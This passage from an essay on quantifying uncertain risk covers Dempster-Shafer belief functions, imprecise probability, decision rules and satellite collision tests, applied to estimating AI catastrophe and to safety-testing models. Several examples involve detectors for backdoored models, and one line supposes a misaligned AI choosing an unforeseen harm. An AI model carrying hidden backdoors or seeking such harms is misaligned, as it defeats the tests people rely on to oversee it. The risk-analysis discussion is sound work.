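If the rest of each expert's mass is evidence of safety, 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29 of the combined mass is in conflict. Dempster's rule discards this mass and divides the remainder by 0.71 so that it sums to one. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because neither expert assigned any mass to ignorance. Yager's rule, a common alternative, moves the conflicting mass to ignorance. That gives 0.03 for catastrophe, 0.68 for safety and 0.29 for ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32.

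The same two answers can therefore support a belief of 32% or about 4%. The belief depends far more on the interpretation of the remainder than on the choice of rule.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats both figures as evidence of safety. A Bayesian with a 50% prior would do the same, since both are below 50%. But if both experts started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence raised A to 15% and B to 20%, then both found evidence of danger, and combining it would give 81%. An analyst who knows only the experts' final figures cannot tell which calculation is right.

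Lohn's intermediate case treats each expert as 30% reliable, which is another number that somebody has to choose. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules nearly agree because only 0.026 of the mass is in conflict. Belief is about 8% and plausibility is just under 60%.

### Experts who have read the same papers

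Multiplying masses is correct only if the experts' evidence is independent. For two witnesses, Shafer requires that learning whether one is reliable not change the probability that the other is, and that nothing systematically bias how their statements interact. Experts on AI risk often rely on the same few papers, so a mistake in one would mislead all of them.

Suppose ten experts each assign 20% to catastrophe on the basis of the same paper. If the other 80% represents ignorance, combining their estimates by Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it represents evidence of safety, the rule gives about one in a million. Both calculations treat the one paper as ten separate pieces of evidence.

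Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share the same evidence. With two experts, this means multiplying their masses for each part of the triplet, taking the square root, and rescaling if the results don't add up to one. The two triplets from the 30% case combine into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between them. Pooling ten identical triplets would give the same triplet.

Pooling has the opposite fault when the experts have separate evidence, because ten independent discoveries count for no more than one. It also gives a conclusion no support if any one expert gives it none. If one expert wrote [0.3, 0, 0.7] and another wrote [0, 0.3, 0.7], the pooled triplet would be [0, 0, 1], as if neither had found anything. Real experts share some of their evidence but not all of it, so the right answer usually lies somewhere between pooling and multiplying, and deciding where takes judgment.

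### Zadeh's paradox

Lohn accepts that some of these methods can lead to paradoxical results, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence and Its Implication* (1986). In Zadeh's best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. One is nearly sure of meningitis and the other of concussion, and each leaves a small chance of a brain tumour. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* assigns 0.9 to each doctor's preferred diagnosis and 0.1 to the tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, so multiplying their values gives 0.01 for agreement and leaves 0.99 as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives the tumour a belief of 1, while Yager's rule gives it 0.01 and treats the other 0.99 as ignorance.

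The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose one expert assigns 90% probability to a technical plateau that keeps AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, and 10% to catastrophe. Another assigns 90% to extremely powerful AI that is safely aligned, and 10% to catastrophe. Each is 90% sure that humanity will be fine, but for incompatible reasons. Dempster's rule combines their opinions into certainty of catastrophe. If the analyst had first merged the two good outcomes into "no catastrophe", the rule would have given a 1.2% probability of catastrophe.

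Defenders of the rule can reply that the result follows from what the doctors said. One ruled out concussion and the other ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour remains. Ordinary probability gives the same answer if the three illnesses start out equally likely. On this view, the problem is that the doctors rule illnesses out too readily, and the remedy is to discount their opinions before combining them. If each doctor is treated as 90% reliable, belief in the tumour falls from 100% to 13%, and meningitis and concussion get 41% each.

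That large change from a small admission of doubt supports the defenders' diagnosis, but it also shows how much the result depends on the discount. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that analysts have no theory for knowing in advance when to trust the result, and denies that discounting can solve every such problem. Another defence, which *DSmT* attributes to Haenni, assumes that the patient can have more than one of the illnesses. *DSmT* replies that this changes the example, because Zadeh's illnesses are mutually exclusive.

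### Pearl's criticisms and Shafer's replies

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl questioned whether belief is the right quantity to calculate. He interprets it as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. For the die, 1/6 is the chance of rolling a face that is known to have a star. Pearl points out that someone repairing a circuit normally wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that a fault in that component is the only possible explanation.

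Hardly any evidence available today could prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, so belief in catastrophe would be low whether the danger was large or small. A minister who saw only a belief of 0.05% might take it for a small risk, which is the same mistake as trusting a diluted collision probability.

Shafer replies that cases like Betty's offer no sensible way to get the probability Pearl wants. He also dislikes describing belief as a probability of proof, since witnesses like Betty will not prove 90% of the time that a tree has fallen on his car. They will usually be talking about something else.

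Pearl's next criticism is that ignorance can vanish from the calculation. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison, and one of them, each with a probability of 1/3, will be executed. Art persuades a guard to name another prisoner who will be released, and the guard names Carl. If Bob is the one who will die, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and nobody knows how likely he was to choose Carl. Depending on that likelihood, Art's probability of execution could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule makes both belief and plausibility exactly 1/2, as though nothing were unknown. It would give the same result if the guard had named Bob, so Art's belief in his own execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears.

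Pearl gives a second example. Mary has made either a ham sandwich or a turkey one, Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul gets $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, yet his belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it. Once he learns the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whichever it is. A person who acted on such beliefs would pay for information that could not change the chance of winning. Pearl concludes that the gap between belief and plausibility does not reliably measure ignorance.

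Shafer answers that Dempster's rule does not apply to the guard's statement. The guard always leaves Art among those who may die, so he isn't choosing his information impartially, and a Bayesian who simply updated on "Carl will be released" would make the same error. This is a good answer, but it means that anyone using the rule has to know how the evidence was selected. A reader of a company's safety report seldom knows how the company decided which results to publish.

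Shafer's answer is less convincing in the sandwich example. He argues that a belief that is bound to rise is troubling only when someone knows in advance exactly what they might learn. Paul knows this, because the filling can only be ham or turkey.

Pearl also criticised a common way of encoding if-then rules. Suppose a safeguard works with 90% certainty if a model is small and 70% if it is large. Someone who didn't know the model's size would still be at least 70% confident that the safeguard works. The usual encoding gives 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, because it requires both rules to hold. With ten model sizes and 90% certainty for each, this encoding would give 35%. As with Grossi's survival stories, dividing the problem more finely changes the answer without adding evidence.

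In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl still held that the method had basic difficulty representing incomplete knowledge, updating it and pooling evidence. In his 1999 message *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, he wrote that interpreting belief as a "probability of necessity" had resolved his difficulties and shown him where the method was useful. Even his 1990 paper praised belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, and Lohn quotes that remark in their favour.

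### Where the masses come from

With repeated trials, an analyst can calculate the masses instead of guessing them. Cuzzolin describes a method of Dempster's for estimating how often something happens. If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the belief that its failure rate is at most t is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. The table uses t = 3%.

| Clean runs | Belief that the rate is at most 3% | Plausibility that it is higher |
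|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% |

Less data leads to less belief in safety, which is the opposite of dilution. The method also meets the validity criterion for this claim, because a model that fails more than 3% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The figures apply only to conditions like those of the tests.

Nobody can run 100 trials of an AI catastrophe, so experts would have to estimate the masses themselves, including the mass that represents their ignorance. An expert who always wrote [0.001, 0.989, 0.01] would show the same false confidence as a forecaster who always answered "1%". Guessed triplets also have no error rates to check against Martin's validity condition.

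Lohn concedes most of this. He calls both probabilities and beliefs "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He thinks beliefs might be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but that beliefs might be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. His main aim is clearer communication. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

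Those questions are worth asking even if nobody turns the answers into numbers. A board that hears "we have little evidence of either danger or safety" learns how limited the evidence is, which it could not learn from an estimate of "1%" alone.

Lohn also suggests that high plausibilities could motivate more aggressive policies, but this argument is weaker because a plausibility close to 100% may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence. Without evidence, every claim has a plausibility of 100%, including the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and the claim that restricting AI will cause one by delaying a technology that would have prevented some other disaster.

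## Imprecise probability

Imprecise probability is another way to avoid relying on a single number. It replaces one probability distribution with a set, which ideally contains every distribution that the evidence does not rule out. The statistician Peter Walley developed one of its standard forms in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

A claim's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of a claim is one minus the lower probability of its denial. When evidence arrives, the analyst updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion.

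Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. Blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and so can yellow, but the two always add up to 2/3. The set therefore contains information that the separate ranges leave out.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg used this urn in 1961 to question ordinary decision theory. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Someone who compares lower probabilities would make both choices, since the lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

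A belief function that assigns a mass of 1/3 to red and 2/3 to {blue, yellow} gives the same ranges for the urn. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that sets of distributions can also represent belief functions. The two methods can give different results when updated on new evidence. In Pearl's three prisoners example, updating every distribution gives a range from 0 to 1/2 for the probability that Art will be executed, while Dempster's rule gives a single figure.

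### A range for a clean test

A company can apply this method to the clean-test formula, p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous, p, is between 1% and 50%, and the test's detection rate, d, is between 20% and 90%. The table gives the risk left after a clean test for the four combinations of the lowest and highest values.

| Prior | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 90% |
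|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9.1% |

The risk is between about 0.1% and 44%. A company with this evidence can't justify rating the model "low risk", although the risk may well be low. If the company knew even less about the test and allowed for a detection rate of zero, the upper bound would rise to 50%. Worse evidence therefore can't make the model look safer, whereas it can make a satellite look safer when the operator uses a single distribution.

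Learning the prior would usually narrow the range most. The odds implied by the possible priors differ by a factor of 99, while the share of dangerous models the test misses varies from 10% to 80%, a factor of eight. If the prior were known to be 10%, the risk would lie between 1.1% and 8.2%. If the detection rate were known to be 50%, the risk would lie between 0.5% and 33%.

The detection rate is easier to measure, however, by running the test on models trained to misbehave. If the test caught 90% of them, the upper value would fall from 44% to 9.1%. If it caught only 20%, the upper value would stay at 44% and the company would need a better test. A test that caught 99% would put the risk between 0.01% and 1%.

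Using a set is different from putting one distribution over the unknown numbers. Spreading probability evenly and independently over both ranges would give a single answer, about 13%. That answer depends on the even spread, an assumption that did not come from the evidence.

Ranges are also useful when nobody knows how two pieces of evidence are related. Suppose two tests each miss half of all dangerous models. The share missed by both tests could be anywhere from zero to half, depending on how much their failures overlap. With a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous, two clean results leave a risk between 0 and 5.3%. Assuming independence would give 2.7%, but the company would have no evidence for that assumption.

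In the earlier satellite example, the two priors gave collision probabilities of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. An operator who kept both priors and received useless tracking data would report the whole range between them. The upper value exceeds the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the operator could not call the encounter safe. But moving the satellite every time this happened would mean moving it for every badly tracked object.

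### Ranges that never narrow, and ranges that widen

An analyst who knows nothing might start with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. That range never narrows, a problem called belief inertia. If a test has a 90% detection rate, a clean result lowers a prior of 50% to 9.1%, but a prior of 99.9999% only to 99.999%. No matter how many clean results arrive, some prior is close enough to 1 to stay high, so the range remains 0 to 1.

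Walley accepted this result. He thought a trivial model was appropriate for complete ignorance but of little practical use, and recommended starting from a nearly complete range. If the range starts at 1% to 99%, three independent clean tests with a 90% detection rate lower the upper value to 9%. If it starts at 1% to 99.9999%, they lower it only to 99.9%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the upper value the analyst starts with. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise probabilities.

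Another proposal is to discard priors that predicted the evidence very badly. Suppose the analyst drops any prior under which the three clean results were less than 1% as likely as under the best prior. This removes every prior above about 99.1%, and updating on the results then narrows the range from 0–100% to 0–10%. However, the analyst had to choose the 1% cut-off.

New evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin. He takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it. It lands with the claim showing.

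Before you looked, the probability of heads was 1/2. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. It would have the same range if the denial were showing.

A company could face a milder version. Suppose exactly half the models in a batch have a hidden backdoor, so each model has a 50% chance of having one before it is tested. The detector's accuracy is somewhere between 20% and 90%, and is the same for models with and without a backdoor. Either result widens the 50% to a range, which is 20% to 90% if the detector flags the model and 10% to 80% if it clears it.

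Dilation is odd but not obviously wrong. People who disagreed about the detector's accuracy would all say 50% before the test and disagree afterwards, without any of them reasoning badly. But dilation makes the width of a range a poor measure of how much evidence is behind it. So does conflicting evidence, since two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes the opposite of dilation, called contraction, in which a range of probabilities narrows no matter what someone learns, so knowledge seems to come from nowhere. Pearl's sandwich bet is an example under Dempster's rule. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes reducing dilation by adding a further level of confidence about the probabilities in the set, which makes the method more complicated.

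### Deciding whether to deploy

A company with a single probability can choose the option with the lowest expected cost, but if it has a set of probabilities, different ones may favour different options. Suppose the company above can deploy its model, delay it, or give it to a few closely watched customers. The costs in this table are invented.

| Option | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost at 0.1% risk | Expected cost at 44% risk |
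|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 44 |
| Delay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Limited release | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a similar example to compare three rules for such choices.

The best-worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. Here that is the limited release, at 18.

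Maximality, which Walley seems to have favoured, rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. Deploying is better than delaying when the risk is below 16.7% and worse when it is above. The limited release is better than delaying when the risk is below 10% and better than deploying when it is above 18%. No option is better than another at every probability in the set, so maximality permits all three.

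E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits an option only if it is best for at least one probability in the set. Deploying is best when the probability of catastrophe is below 16.7%, and delaying is best when it is higher. At 16.7%, both have an expected loss of 16.7, which is less than the limited release's 18, so the limited release is never best. E-admissibility therefore rejects the limited release, which the best-worst-case rule selects.

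If the only options are to deploy or delay, the best-worst-case rule says delay, while the other two rules permit either and so give a board no advice. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) reports a similar disagreement over six bets on a coin with a 28% to 70% chance of heads. The best-worst-case rule permits one bet, E-admissibility permits three others, and maximality permits all four.

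Troffaes points out that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the range of probabilities narrows, whereas the best-worst-case rule usually gives one answer even under complete ignorance. If the company measured its detection rate at 90%, the risk would be at most 9.1%. The expected loss would then be at most 9.1 from deploying and at least 18.2 from delaying, so deploying would be the choice under all three rules.

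A wide range of probabilities can also be enough for a decision when the catastrophe is so severe that even the lowest probability justifies delay. If the harm from a dangerous model were 20,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from deploying would exceed the loss from delaying even at a risk of 0.1%, so all three rules would favour delay.

### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, a well-known objection to imprecise probability, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines someone who gives rain a probability between 10% and 80%, cares only about money, and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

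| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 depending on the probability of rain, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Under a permissive rule such as maximality, the person may refuse A and then B. But accepting both guarantees $5, so Elga considers refusing both irrational. Someone with an exact probability would always accept at least one.

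Elga then considers rules that would prevent this. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which seems too precise a price if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability. Another rule narrows the person's range after each choice. Elga objects that someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. The person could instead plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that B has the same possible payouts whether or not anyone offered A earlier, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

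Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that it fails against the best-worst-case rule. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead sees that accepting A will lead to accepting B and gaining a guaranteed $5, while refusing A will lead to refusing B and getting nothing.

That rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone can bet on a model from the batch in which half have backdoors, winning $3 if it has one and losing $2 if not. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents. After the detector's verdict, its lowest expected value is −$1 if the detector flags the model and −$1.50 if it clears it. The person would refuse the bet in both cases, and so would pay up to 50 cents not to hear the verdict. A company following this rule might avoid a safety test for the same reason.

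Other replies keep the permissive rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets, and adds that a bad decision rule would not show that imprecise beliefs are mistaken. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends imprecise models partly on the grounds that exact ones represent agnosticism badly.

These replies are enough to defend ranges as a description of evidence, but Elga's bets show a danger in using ranges to make decisions. A company could rely on the 0.1% when deciding whether to deploy a model and on the 44% when asking for public money to study its dangers, and maximality might permit both decisions. The safest response is to judge the decisions as a single plan.

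### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

A range from 0.1% to 44% may be as hard to justify as a single probability of 13%. The range came from a prior between 1% and 50%, and a different analyst might have chosen 2% and 40%. The risk would then range from 0.2% to 35%, and the deployment decision under each of the three rules would stay the same. But if the highest prior were 20%, the highest risk would be 16.7%, and the best-worst-case rule would lead to full deployment instead of a limited release.

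Some philosophers answer that a range need not have exact ends. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise belief as vague in the way that "bald" is vague, and argues that this also avoids Elga's conclusion. Lyon (2017) also develops a model of vague belief. This seems a fair account of what people believe, but a calculation still needs numbers.

The objection holds for guessed endpoints, but it is weaker when an endpoint comes from evidence, such as the lowest detection rate in a series of trials. An analyst can also vary the endpoints and report where the decision changes. In the deployment example, the board would learn that setting the highest prior at 20% leads to different advice than setting it at 50%, and could ask for the reasons behind each figure.

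### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes. A range for the probability that AI disables power grids, for example, does not cover a disaster that nobody has imagined. Grossi's unlisted survival stories raised the same problem.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for reducing the number of unimagined disasters. It sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". In each round, one team writes a detailed story of a new catastrophe, and insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and cost. The organisers add the results to a running estimate, publish it, and begin another round.

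The model for this is an exercise the US government runs under its terrorism insurance programme. One scenario asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Nothing like it had happened, but the details gave the insurers something definite to price. Carpenter and colleagues also want each story to include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so that the story suggests a precaution.

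They give a simple formula for what an analyst misses by not speculating. If the analyst would notice a type of imagined catastrophe with probability π anyway, the expected loss is too low by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss.

Suppose such a catastrophe would occur once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it would, on average, underestimate the loss by $1.4 billion a year.

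The writers and underwriters work separately because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Underwriters who did not write the story can give it a probability close to zero. Each new type of catastrophe adds to the total probability, so a team that kept writing stories could make AI look very dangerous unless somebody was willing to reject them.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the underwriters' estimates against reality until a catastrophe happens. Their basic model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which would not hold if the underwriters all relied on the same mistaken idea. It also treats catastrophes as independent, although one could trigger others. The scenario writers may share blind spots, and a misaligned AI might choose a kind of harm nobody had imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some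 scenarios secret.

The process produces no estimate for catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. A board could then be too reassured by a long list of scenarios with a small total risk, because the list doesn't show how much is missing.

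## Frequentist alternatives

When experts guess a range or a set of beliefs, nobody can check how often such guesses mislead. The designer of a frequentist method instead sets a limit on how often it may mislead its users, then builds it to stay within that limit whatever the truth is, without using a prior.

### The validity criterion

Balch and colleagues take their limit from the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1, it requires that

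Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

Over repeated data sets, a false claim may get 99% belief at most 1% of the time, and 90% belief at most 10% of the time. A 99% belief then has a definite meaning, because the data would seldom produce it if the claim were false. Martin compares this to calibrating a measuring instrument. Without a scale, nobody can tell how large a belief must be to justify a conclusion.

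Confidence regions meet the criterion if the analyst gives 95% belief to any claim that contains the whole 95% confidence region and zero to every other claim. A method for computing these regions captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated uses. A false claim excludes the true value, so it can contain the whole region and receive 95% belief only when the region also excludes the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time.

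For the 500-gram parcel, a reading of 501 grams gives a 95% region from 499.04 to 502.96 grams. The claim that the parcel weighs more than 499 grams gets 95% belief. The bell curve always gave at least 96% to the false claim that the weight is outside the interval from 499.95 to 500.05 grams. That claim now gets zero, because part of the region lies inside that interval. It would get 95% only if the reading were off by more than about 2 grams, which happens 4.4% of the time.

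Martin and colleagues point out that a confidence distribution yields intervals that capture the truth at the stated rate, yet still has false confidence in some claims because it adds up the confidence in separate pieces. Their remedy gives every possible value a plausibility. Belief in a claim is then one minus the plausibility of the most plausible value that would make the claim false, so no false claim can get much belief while the true value remains plausible. They tried this on the false claim about the miss distance in which the confidence distribution had false confidence, and belief in it tended to be low.

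### Moving satellites when their ellipsoids overlap

For satellites, Balch and colleagues use ellipsoids that operators already compute. Each surrounds a satellite's predicted position and extends four standard deviations (4σ) in every direction. If the errors are normally distributed, an ellipsoid contains the true position 99.89% of the time. The chance that at least one of two ellipsoids misses its satellite is at most 0.227%, twice the 0.1134% chance for a single ellipsoid, even if the two satellites' errors are related.

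The operator moves a satellite whenever the ellipsoids overlap or come within the combined radius R of each other. If two satellites are about to collide and each is inside its ellipsoid, this rule always flags the encounter. It can miss a collision only if a satellite is outside its ellipsoid, so it misses at most 0.227% of real collisions, however poor the tracking is.

Balch and colleagues describe the 0.227% as a cap on the rate of collisions over a large number of encounters. This is true, but the actual rate can be much lower. In the earlier example, only one pass in a million would end in a collision without any manoeuvres, and the rule would reduce that to about two in a billion if every manoeuvre worked.

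The guarantee holds only if the errors are normal, unbiased and of known size. If the real errors were twice as large as assumed, each ellipsoid would contain its satellite only 74% of the time, and the cap would rise from 0.227% to 52%. Hejduk and Snow report that the uncertainties supplied with US military tracking data do not always match the actual errors. The satellites' size matters too. C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) describes two satellites that passed each other harmlessly after estimates of their collision risk had ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 as details of their size, shape and paths emerged.

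### The price in manoeuvres

Suppose the position uncertainty S is 200 metres and R is 5 metres. A 4σ rule on the miss distance flags every pass with an estimated miss below about 800 metres. If crossing points are evenly spread, the share of flagged passes that end in a collision is about (5/800)², or roughly 1 in 25,000.

The table compares this rule with the usual one, which flags a pass when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. For each rule, it shows how many passes are flagged for every pass that is really heading for a collision.

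| S | Probability rule: passes flagged | Collisions caught | 4σ rule: passes flagged | Collisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 780 | 98% | 1,600 | 99.97% |
| 200 m | 3,600 | 68% | 25,600 | 99.97% |
| 500 m | 0 | 0% | 160,000 | 99.97% |

With good tracking, the 4σ rule requires about twice as many manoeuvres as the probability rule and catches nearly all the collisions that the probability rule misses. With S at 200 metres, catching the remaining 32% of collisions takes 22,000 extra manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre costs 1 unit and a collision 5,000, as in the earlier example, those manoeuvres would cost 22,000 units and save 1,600.

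NASA's analysts object to the rule for this reason. Hejduk and colleagues examined encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018, focusing on those in the dilution region. They compared the usual threshold with a rule that requires a manoeuvre whenever a 95% confidence ellipse touches the collision disc.

| Time before the encounter | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | 95% ellipse touches the disc | Ratio |
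|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 378 | 6.4 |
| 2 days | 48 | 364 | 7.6 |
| 1 day | 33 | 335 | 10.2 |

Changing the confidence level to 90% or 99% made little difference. A 50% ellipse would reduce the number of manoeuvres, but Hejduk and colleagues doubted that anyone would consider it protection. They also expected a new radar to multiply the number of tracked objects by three to ten, with most of the new ones badly tracked. They reported that Balch accepted the rule might be unworkable in practice and hoped others would develop something more usable from it.

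The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Hejduk and Snow say that the collision probability suits an operator who asks whether the data justify a manoeuvre, while overlapping ellipsoids suit one who asks whether the data rule out a collision. When the data are poor, the answer to both questions is no, so the first operator does not manoeuvre and the second does.

Balch and colleagues answer that overlapping ellipsoids show only that the data have not ruled out a collision, and that an operator with several days to spare should usually collect more data, which shrinks the ellipsoids, before deciding. The calculation supports them, since reducing S from 200 to 50 metres cuts the number of flagged passes to a sixteenth. In NASA's counts, however, the number of flagged events fell by only 11% between three days and one day before the encounter, so ordinary tracking did not solve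 the problem. Extra observations of selected objects might do more.

### Testing the miss distance

Elkantassi and Davison proposed a related method, which starts by assuming that a collision is about to happen and asks whether the data contradict this. Morris and colleagues explain a simplified version that assumes a direct hit. The analyst calculates how often tracking errors alone would produce an estimated miss at least as large as the observed one, D. With equal uncertainty in every direction, this frequency, called a p-value, is

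p = exp(−D²/2S²).

The operator dismisses the encounter only if p is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the operator would wrongly dismiss 1% of direct hits, whether S is 50 metres or 5 kilometres.

The approximation for the collision probability P contains the same expression:

P ≈ (R²/2S²) × p.

The factor R²/2S² causes dilution. The test drops it, so its detection rate does not depend on S.

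Using a p-value threshold does not remove the false alarms. Morris and colleagues report preliminary NASA work in which a threshold of 1 in 10,000 required about eight times as many manoeuvres as the usual probability rule. A threshold of 1% would still be too costly for many operators. They note that a threshold of 10% or more would catch at least as large a share of collisions as the probability rule does now, and that fixed detection rates could be worth the cost for large constellations that manoeuvre automatically.

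However, a constant detection rate can require many more manoeuvres to catch the same share of collisions. Suppose R is 5 metres, S is 50 metres for half of all encounters and 500 metres for the rest, and crossing points are evenly spread. The probability rule catches 98% of collisions in the well-tracked half and none in the other half, or 49% overall, with about 390 manoeuvres for each real collision. A test that caught 49% in both halves would need about 6,800. The probability rule needs fewer because it calls for manoeuvres where each one is most likely to prevent a collision.

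*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on more than 75,000 real encounters from NASA's records, using data from about 12 hours before closest approach. With both thresholds at 1 in 10,000, the collision probability flagged 315 encounters and the test flagged 11,576, including all 315. With its threshold raised to 10%, the test flagged 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. When every uncertainty was made ten times smaller and both thresholds were 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 1,791 encounters and the collision probability flagged 197. The records contain no collisions, so the comparison shows how many extra encounters the test flags but not whether it would catch collisions that the collision probability would miss.

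Elkantassi and colleagues describe the test's null hypothesis as a safe miss in one place and a collision in another. Their counts make sense only if it is a collision, because the test flags encounters for which the data cannot rule out a collision. They cite simulations with equal numbers of collisions and misses, in which the test distinguished them better than the collision probability did. But real misses outnumber collisions so heavily that even a test that rarely flagged a miss would produce thousands of false alarms per collision.

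### Confidence that does not vanish

Another proposal from 2025, *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*, develops the method of Cunen and colleagues. Confidence in a collision is again a p-value, here for the hypothesis that the two satellites would only just touch. The paper adds the explanation that this confidence does not fade as data get worse because part of it is assigned to a distance of exactly zero.

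Suppose the combined radius is 2 and the estimated distance is 1. With an error of 1, the method gives 92% confidence in a collision, and the flat-prior calculation gives a probability of 73%. If the error is 100, the confidence rises to almost 100%, while the flat-prior probability falls to almost zero.

The lump of confidence at zero also fixes a problem with ordinary confidence intervals. With an error of 1, the standard two-sided 90% interval for the distance is empty whenever the estimate is below 0.32. An operator would then get no answer about the encounters that look most dangerous, even though the intervals contain the true distance 90% of the time. In these cases, the confidence distribution puts at least 95% of its confidence on a distance of zero.

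The method avoids dilution and meets the validity criterion for the claim that the satellites will miss, but as a result it too produces false alarms. As the errors grow, confidence in a collision becomes equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%, whether or not the satellites will collide. An operator who moved a satellite whenever this confidence exceeded 5% would do so in 95% of encounters with useless data.

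The paper argues that guaranteeing reliability for every claim, not just for whether the satellites will collide, has a drawback. For two satellites that only just collide, the belief-function version assigns zero belief to a collision half the time, so an operator who dismissed encounters on that basis would miss half of such collisions. This is a good reason not to treat low belief as safety, but it does not affect the rule of Balch and colleagues, under which operators move a satellite as long as a collision remains plausible.

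These methods let an operator choose the detection rate in advance, but when the data are poor, catching nearly every collision still requires many needless manoeuvres.

### Failure-free trials

AI developers can get a similar guarantee from a test they can repeat. As in the belief-function calculation for clean test runs, a model that fails at a rate t has a chance of (1 − t)ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

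(1 − t)ⁿ = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
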